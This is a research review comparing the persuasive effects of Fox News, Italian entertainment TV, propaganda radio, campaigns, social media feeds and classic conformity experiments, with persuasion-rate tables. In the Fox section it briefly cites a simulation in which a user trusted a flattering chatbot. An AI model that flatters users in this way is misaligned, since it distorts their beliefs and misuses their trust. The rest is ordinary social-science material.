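The persuasion rate depends heavily on who counts as a viewer. It is 3% to 8% if viewers include anyone who remembered watching Fox in the past week, and 11% to 28% if they include only people whose viewing diary showed at least one full half-hour of Fox. The second range is higher because the same votes are divided among fewer people. Some of the votes came from people who would otherwise have stayed at home, an effect DellaVigna and Kaplan later estimated separately in *The Political Impact of Media Bias*.

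The Fox study also offers some indirect evidence about reasoning. When a channel is new, a viewer who hears it praise George W. Bush can sensibly take the praise as a sign that he is a good candidate. Once she realizes that the channel leans Republican, she should discount the praise, and its effect on her vote should fade. Fox's effect didn't fade between 2000 and 2004, and it may have grown. One explanation is that viewers didn't allow enough for the slant, much as the user in Chandra and colleagues' simulation trusted a flattering chatbot. But Fox was also gaining viewers, which could have hidden a decline in its effect on each of them.

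Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, found that nearly 40% of the towns in the original comparison group could get Fox. With corrected data, the original method gives an effect of 0.26 to 0.36 points. They also devised a new test, which uses the tendency of people to watch a channel more when it has a low number in the cable line-up. Where Fox's channel number was one standard deviation lower, people watched it for about 2.5 minutes more a week, which raised the Republican vote among the extra viewers by 0.3 points. Satellite subscribers in the same places, who had a national line-up, did not watch more Fox, so its channel number on cable didn't just reflect local taste.

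2.5 minutes a week adds up to less than nine hours over a four-year election cycle. Using a model built on these results, Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that Fox converted 58% of its initially Democratic viewers in 2000, 27% in 2004 and 28% in 2008. The rates for MSNBC, which moved to the left after 2006, were 16%, 0% and 8% in those years. The 58% estimate is at least double earlier estimates for the same channel and election, and it relies on assumptions about how viewing changes a person's ideology.

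The model also implies that Fox would have had a larger audience if it had been more centrist. In 2008, people would have watched it for about 95 minutes a week instead of roughly 60. If so, Fox didn't get its influence by doing everything it could to hold attention, since the slant that changed votes also reduced its audience.

### Italian entertainment television

A television channel may be able to change votes without broadcasting news. In the early 1980s, Silvio Berlusconi built a television network, later called Mediaset, by buying local stations. In 1985 about half of Italians could get a good signal, and by 1990 nearly all could. Until 1991 the network carried no news programmes, only soap operas, cartoons, quiz shows, films and sport.

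Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2017), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, compared nearby Italian municipalities where the signal from Berlusconi's television network varied because of the terrain between them and the transmitter. A one standard deviation increase in signal strength in 1985 raised his party's vote share by 0.85 percentage points in 1994, when he first ran for office. Places that received the network early had it for only about three years longer than the rest, but the difference in voting lasted for five elections, until 2008. Signal strength did not predict how the same places had voted between 1976 and 1992.

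The effect was close to 10 points among people who first got the channels before the age of 10 or after 55. The older viewers seem to have grown attached to the network and then watched its news, which favoured Berlusconi. Those who got the channels as children did worse as adults on tests of numeracy and literacy and took less interest in politics. Durante and colleagues argue that this made them more receptive to Berlusconi's simple language.

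The test scores come closest to showing harm to the ability to reason of all the broadcasting research described here. The harm may be due as much to the news and educational programmes the children gave up, which the public broadcaster offered far more of, as to what they watched instead. The tests also measured numeracy and literacy, which are not the same as judging evidence well. Still, the finding is a reason to be careful with short experiments on adults, which could not detect an effect that begins in childhood and takes years to appear.

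### Radio in Germany and Rwanda

In Germany, radio had opposite effects on the Nazi vote under different governments. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared areas with better and worse access to radio. While the democratic government controlled political broadcasts, the Nazi vote grew more slowly in areas with better access. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the stations switched to Nazi propaganda, and by the March election the effect had reversed.

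Later broadcasts led to more antisemitic acts in places with a long history of antisemitism, but fewer in places where it had been rare. This fits Mercier's view that propaganda works mainly on people who already agree with it, but it also shows that propaganda can do great harm without converting its opponents.

During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the radio station RTLM urged its listeners to kill Tutsi. Hills blocked its signal in some villages, which allowed the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott to compare villages with and without reception in *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014). He attributed about 10% of participation in the violence, or some 51,000 perpetrators, to the station. Much of the station's effect on militia violence came from violence spreading to neighbouring villages, including ones without reception.

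The political scientist Scott Straus had earlier examined the timing and reach of the broadcasts and interviewed perpetrators, and he concluded that radio was not a primary cause of the genocide. The two findings are compatible if the station added to violence that had other causes. The figures also do not show that listeners came to believe what they heard. Some may have joined in because they heard in the broadcasts that the authorities approved and that others would take part.

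### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

Votes and violence are poor measures of belief. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla measured beliefs directly in an experiment with 763 regular Fox viewers, reported in *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*. In September 2020, they offered to pay a random 40% of the viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, for up to seven hours a week.

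After a month, the viewers who got the offer were 5 points more likely to believe that people could suffer from long Covid. They were 13 points less likely to agree that Black Lives Matter activists would shoot many more police officers if Joe Biden won. Most of them went back to Fox once the payments stopped, and much of the difference had faded two months later.

Long Covid is real, so on that question the switch to CNN made people's beliefs more accurate. Broockman and Kalla attribute the results partly to what each channel leaves out, since viewers can't weigh facts their channel never mentions. One-sided selection also explained much of the harm in the experiments on feeds and chatbots. But the change in viewing was large, since someone who watched all the CNN on offer would have seen about 28 hours of it in a month.

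### Campaigns and advertisements

Political campaigns have a much worse record of persuading people. Kalla and Broockman analysed 49 field experiments in the United States and found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, about zero effect on whom people chose in a general election. Campaigns can persuade people early in a race, but voters have often forgotten the message by election day. Persuasion works better in primaries and referendums, where voters have no party label to guide them.

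The same kind of message looks effective in a laboratory. DellaVigna and Kaplan calculated a persuasion rate of 8% from experiments in which 1,716 people saw a 30-second political advertisement and stated their voting intentions at the end of the session. The contrast with the field results suggests that any study of feeds or chatbots that questioned people straight afterwards may overstate the effect.

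Getting people to vote at all is easier. In a New Haven experiment, turnout was 47.2% among people assigned a visit from a canvasser and 44.8% among the rest. Only 28% of the first group received a visit, so the persuasion rate was about 16%. For leaflets it was 1%.

Advertisements for ordinary products have mixed results too. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe an experiment on more than 1.5 million Yahoo users. Those assigned to see a shop's advertisements spent 3% more there than the others, but even with so many people, that difference could have been due to chance. A company may profit from a 3% rise in sales even if the effect is too small for researchers to detect.

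### The spread of Twitter and mobile internet

Economists have used the uneven spread of newer media to estimate their effects, as they did with the arrival of Fox. Twitter became popular after the South by Southwest festival in Texas in March 2007, and more people joined in the home counties of those who followed the festival. Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Social Media on Elections*, used this head start to compare otherwise similar counties. They estimate that 10% more Twitter users in a county lowered Donald Trump's vote share by about 0.2 percentage points in 2016 and 2020.

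Gauthier and colleagues found the opposite on X in 2023, when the algorithm moved opinion to the right. However, they measured the effect of the platform's ranking, while Fujiwara and colleagues measured the effect of having more people on the platform. The platform's owner and content had also changed. Fujiwara and colleagues link their result to the liberal slant of tweets at the time, which probably influenced moderate voters most. As with German radio, the direction of the effect seems to have depended on the content.

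Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, studied the arrival of mobile internet in 116 countries, using surveys of about 840,000 people between 2008 and 2017. On average, people approved of their government less after they got access. Approval fell only where the government did not censor the internet, and it fell more where the government censored the press and television.

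The loss of trust here was partly justified, although lost trust is often listed among the harms of social media. When real corruption came to light, as in the Panama Papers, people in areas with mobile internet became more likely to see their government as corrupt. In Europe, however, the votes that governing parties lost went to populist parties rather than to the rest of the opposition. Better information about corruption may have turned people against the government, but it doesn't explain why only populists gained.

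### The results side by side

| Medium | What researchers compared | Effect | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 2000 | Towns with and without it, over up to 4 years | Republican vote up 0.4 to 0.7 points | 3–8% or 11–28%, depending on who counts as a viewer |
| Fox News, 2000–2008 | Lower and higher channel positions | Republican vote up 0.3 points for 2.5 minutes a week | 27–58%, from a model |
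| Italian entertainment TV | Stronger and weaker signals in 1985 | Berlusconi's vote up 0.85 points | Not calculated |
| Radio in Rwanda | Villages with and without reception | About 10% of participation in the violence | Not calculated |
| CNN in place of Fox | Viewers with and without payment, for a month | 5 to 13 points on the beliefs described above | Not calculated |
| Campaign contact and advertising | People with and without contact | About zero on choice of candidate | About zero |
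| X's algorithm | Ranked and chronological feeds, for 7 weeks | 5.5 points on the Trump investigations | 7–10% |
| | | None detected on partisanship | Near zero |
| Twitter | Counties with more and fewer users | Trump's vote down 0.2 points for 10% more users | Not calculated |
| Mobile internet | Regions before and after access | Lower approval of government | Not calculated |

On the question about Trump, the effect of X's algorithm falls within the range for Fox. But an opinion about a current event is easier to change than a vote, and partisanship, the closest measure to a vote in the X experiment, did not change.

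### Are feeds weaker?

The best evidence that feeds are weaker comes from the 2020 experiments. Paying people to leave Facebook tests the effect of having a platform, as the Fox study tests the effect of having a channel. Five extra weeks on Facebook shifted votes by the equivalent of 13 people in every 1,000 switching from Biden to Trump, though the result narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for significance. If 60% of participants would not otherwise have voted for Trump, that is a persuasion rate of about 2% (0.013 ÷ 0.6). The experiments that changed Facebook's ranking found no effect on political attitudes.

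There are two good reasons to expect this. An hour of Fox is an hour of politics from one side, whereas politics made up about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw. People who use feeds also have other sources, while German radio listeners in 1933 had no domestic station that opposed the Nazis. Slanted media seem to have more influence when they face little competition. Fox had a smaller effect in towns with more cable channels, and mobile internet had a larger effect where the government censored other media.

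But the gap is partly due to the studies comparing different things. A town that got Fox gained a whole channel, whereas the participants who switched feeds on X were already on the platform. Politics made up about half of the posts in both feeds, and the ranked feed was only slightly more conservative. A study that gave some viewers the usual Fox schedule and others the same programmes in a different order would probably find little effect too.

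The studies also differ in how long people were exposed. Fox had up to four years to influence voters before the 2000 election, and some Italian children grew up with Mediaset, while the experiments on feeds lasted from ten days to six months. The average effect of campaign advertising is no guide to the effect of long exposure to a feed, because a feed, like a television channel, can repeat a slant every day, while a leaflet arrives once and the other side sends its own.

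Personalisation might also hide a feed's effect on voting. A television channel pushes all its viewers the same way, but a feed could push left-wing users to the left and right-wing users to the right, leaving the average vote unchanged. But if this happened on a large scale, the experiments on Facebook and Instagram should have found more polarisation, and they did not.

Publication bias probably inflates the figures for older media, because journals tend to print striking results and researchers tend to drop dull ones. Economists studying television usually work with old records, which they can analyse in many ways. An early draft of the Fox study found no effect. The Meta researchers, by contrast, specified their main outcomes in advance and published the null results. The best protection against publication bias is to analyse a complete collection of experiments. In *How Experiments Help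 Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues analysed all 146 advertising experiments in one company's archive and found small differences in how well the advertisements worked.

The evidence suggests that reordering a feed for a few weeks persuades fewer people than a slanted channel does over several years. It doesn't show that a feed would be less persuasive than a channel if its owner slanted it as strongly for as long. Fox, German radio and X's ranked feed all seem to have moved opinion in the direction of their content.

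## Comparison with ordinary social conformity

People also change their answers, and sometimes their minds, to match the people around them. Psychologists studied this behavior, called conformity, long before social media feeds existed. Some of their experiments produced much larger effects than the experiments on feeds and chatbots, so one could argue that technology adds little to ordinary peer pressure. To test that argument, we need to know what participants believed as well as what they said.

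### Asch's line experiments

Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, invited 123 male American college students to what looked like a test of visual judgement. Each joined a group of about six to eight others in a classroom. The experimenter showed them one card with a single line and another with three lines, and everyone in turn said aloud which of the three matched the first. The others were working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. For example, they matched a 3-inch line with one of 3¾ or 4¼ inches. The participant sat second to last, so he heard nearly everyone else's answer before giving his own.

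Participants in the group made errors in 36.8% of these rounds, compared with 0.7% for a separate set of 37 students who wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's. About a quarter of the 123 participants in the group never gave a wrong answer, and six gave one every time. Asch showed each of the six comparisons again later in the session. Four produced about as many errors as before and two produced more. This is little evidence that the pressure built up, though the session lasted only 20 minutes.

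Asch interviewed the participants straight afterwards. Of the 54 he asked, 70% said the others had made them doubt their own accuracy. Some had decided the group must be right, even though the lines still looked different to them. Others knew the group was wrong but didn't want to seem odd. A very few insisted they had always named the line that looked right. People who had given in often remembered doing so only once or twice.

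Asch then explained the trick and showed the lines again to those who had made many errors. This time they all judged correctly, so any false beliefs about the lines hadn't lasted.

### Paying for correct answers, and asking about politics

*Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined 133 studies from 17 countries that used Asch's line task. It found that conformity had declined in the United States since the 1950s and tended to be higher in collectivist countries, where people put more weight on the goals of their family or group. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) cites an average error rate of 25% for the 44 closest replications in that analysis.

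Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment at the University of Bern in 2021, with five confederates in each group and 202 students in the final analysis. The error rate was 33%, and it fell to 25% when students earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer. Some students had apparently gone along with the group because no money was at stake, but most of the effect remained with the payment.

Offering money for accuracy may increase conformity when a question is hard. In an earlier experiment that Franzen and Mader describe, a $20 prize for the best performers roughly halved conformity on an easy task but increased it on a difficult one. The evidence is weak because the experiment had only 90 participants, but the result is plausible, since people who badly want the right answer and can't find it themselves have a good reason to listen to others.

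The Bern students also answered five yes-or-no questions about politics, again after hearing the confederates. 72% of students agreed that trade unions should have more power when the confederates said so, compared with 29% when the confederates said they shouldn't. Across the five questions, the average gap was 38 percentage points. This gap is between students who were pushed in opposite directions, so the effect of one group compared with no group is probably about half as large.

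After this, the students went to separate rooms and filled in a questionnaire that measured personality and intelligence. If it had repeated the political questions, Franzen and Mader could have seen how many students still held the opinion they had just expressed.

### Two reasons to go along

Textbooks such as BCcampus' *Influencing and Conforming* distinguish informational influence, in which people conform because others may know better, from normative influence, in which they conform to fit in.

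Suppose Amira has no idea whether the local beach is safe for swimming, and five friends tell her it isn't. If each friend checked separately and is right 70% of the time, each answer multiplies the odds that it is unsafe by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3. Together, the five answers raise the probability from 50% to about 99%. If four of the friends were just repeating the first, she has the evidence of only one answer and should be only 70% sure.

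Amira might instead agree with her friends to avoid an argument, saying that the beach is unsafe while still thinking there is a 50% chance that it is. She may come to believe what she keeps saying, but she doesn't have to believe it to fit in. Informational influence, by contrast, works only by changing her beliefs.

Following others for information is often good reasoning, as long as people don't count copied opinions as independent evidence. Some of Asch's participants made a similar mistake by following the group even though they suspected that the others were copying the first man. One said, "The more conformity among the group, the more it made me conform."

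Bond and Smith report a good deal of support for the view that people in Asch's situation mostly comply in public while keeping their own opinion. Researchers can check this by letting some participants answer privately after hearing the group. However, *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* warns that being the only one to answer privately may affect participants.

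Opinions may be easier to change than judgements about lines. In experiments from 1955 that Franzen and Mader summarise, Richard Crutchfield collected answers anonymously, which gave people less reason to please the group. He asked whether a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened. Of the 40 people who answered alone, 19% agreed, compared with 58% of the 50 who answered under group pressure. The participants may have taken the others' answers as information about a question they had rarely considered.

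### Songs and upvotes

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website where 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. A fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, and each world had its own download counts, which started at zero.

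A song's share of downloads varied more between the eight worlds than between groups of people who chose without seeing the counts, so downloads did not depend only on the songs. The gap between popular and unpopular songs was also wider in every world than in those groups. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere in the charts.

Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. In the first run, each visitor saw the songs in a random order. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw the most downloaded songs at the top of a single column, and both effects became stronger. The second run is the closest the experiment comes to a ranked feed. However, people also tend to click on whatever is at the top of a list, so conformity may not explain all of the increase. The visitors also differed between the runs, with 36% female in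 the first and 74% in the second.

*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up study with 12,207 people, reversed the popularity figures so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

A like rewards the person who posted, but it also tells readers what other people think. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested how seeing other people's ratings affects readers' own ratings on a news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, according to MIT News, they randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments. A single false upvote made readers 32% more likely to give a comment a positive rating. If 50 readers in 1,000 would have upvoted a comment without the false upvote, 66 would upvote it with one.

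Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that a false upvote raised comments' final scores by 25%. A false downvote had no such lasting effect on average, because some readers added their own downvotes while others corrected it. The researchers found little sign that the upvote had simply attracted more generous voters, and concluded that at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinion of the comment. Readers didn't follow earlier votes blindly, but they were much better at correcting unfair criticism than unearned praise.

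### Friends' faces on election day

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook ran an experiment on 61 million American adults. According to National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook*, 98% of them saw a "social message" at the top of their feed that encouraged them to vote and showed pictures of friends who had already said they had voted. A smaller group saw the message without the pictures, and another saw no message.

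Researchers compared the groups using public voting records. Live Science's *Facebook Friends Carry Huge Influence on Voter Turnout* reports that people who saw their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than those who saw the plain message. The plain message had no effect on voting. The researchers estimated that the social message brought out about 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through their close friends.

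Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. They assigned people separately to a banner at the top of the page listing friends who had voted, and to stories in the feed about those friends. The two together raised turnout by 0.24 percentage points (plausible range 0.03 to 0.44). Neither had a clear effect on its own.

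Each close friend assigned to the banner raised a person's chance of voting by a further 0.10 percentage points. People had about five such friends on average, so for every extra vote the experiment produced directly, it produced about two more among friends (5 × 0.10 ÷ 0.24). The effect of the feed stories did not spread to friends in this way. Jones and colleagues estimated a total of 270,000 extra votes by extrapolating from 13 states with about 40% of the country's registered voters.

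### Does technology add much to peer pressure?

The Facebook results partly support the argument that social influence on platforms is ordinary conformity. Facebook's request to vote had no effect unless it came with friends' faces, and the effect spread between people who probably knew each other offline. But Facebook could show millions of people their friends' choices in a day, whereas Asch needed a roomful of confederates to put pressure on one student.

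The persuasion rate allows a rough comparison of strength. For Asch's students it is (0.368 − 0.007) ÷ (1 − 0.007), or 36%. For the 2012 Facebook message, about 74% of people would have voted anyway, so the rate is 0.0024 ÷ 0.26, or 0.9%.

| Influence | How people responded | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Group giving wrong answers about lines (Asch) | Aloud, at once | 36% |
| The same, with payment for correct answers (Franzen and Mader) | Aloud, at once | Up to 25% |
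| Group agreeing with a political statement (Franzen and Mader) | Aloud, at once | About 29% |
| X's algorithm, on the Trump investigations | In a survey, after 7 weeks | 7–10% |
| Facebook's voting message, 2012 | By voting | About 1% |

The 25% is an upper limit because some of the lines were hard to tell apart, and no students in Bern judged them alone. The 29% is based on the assumption that students would have answered halfway between the two groups if they had heard neither.

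A few strangers in a room changed people's spoken answers several times as often as X's algorithm changed survey answers, but some of the people who spoke were not persuaded and only wanted to avoid standing out. X's users answered the survey without a group listening, so their answers are probably closer to what they believed. To compare the two fairly, we would need to know how many of the Bern students held their new opinion in private, and how many still held it seven weeks later. If only one in four did, the 29% would fall to about 7%, the same as the lower figure for X.

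Converting Asch's result to standard deviations doesn't make it comparable with the 0.12 SD on X. His participants made 4.4 errors on average, compared with 0.1 for students judging alone. That difference is about 1.1 SD using the spread among his participants, but about 12 SD using the spread among the students judging alone, whose scores hardly varied. We can't get a rate for belief from the song and upvote experiments either, because there is no correct opinion of a song and the experiments recorded downloads and votes.

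### Choosing which peers people see

The whole comparison is also open to the objection that feeds may work through conformity. People can only conform to opinions they notice, and a ranking system affects which opinions they notice and how popular those opinions look.

Suppose Tom has 100 friends who each write one post about closing the town library, 30 in favour and 70 against. The posts in favour start more arguments, so the ranking algorithm is three times as likely to show him each of those. If he sees 7 of the posts against, he can expect to see about 9 of those in favour, or 56% of the total. A view that 30% of his friends hold then looks like the majority view, although none of them has lied. Tom may keep quiet to fit in, or he may conclude that so many sensible people must have a point. Either would be ordinary conformity, except that most of his friends hold the opposite view.

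The experiments support parts of this account. In the music market, the same songs succeeded or failed depending on which earlier choices people saw, and a single fake upvote raised a comment's final score. Engagement-based ranking also gave Bluesky users a mistaken picture of their network. If the reply is right, it makes little sense to ask how much a feed adds to peer pressure, because the feed's effect would already be part of the pressure people feel.

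There is much less evidence for the last step, in which a mistaken picture of other people changes a person's own beliefs. The Bluesky users' mistake didn't measurably change even what they posted, liked or shared. Researchers could test this step by showing some people a random sample of their friends' posts on an issue and showing others the posts that engagement-based ranking picks. A few weeks later, the researchers could privately ask all the participants for their own views and what they think their friends' views are.
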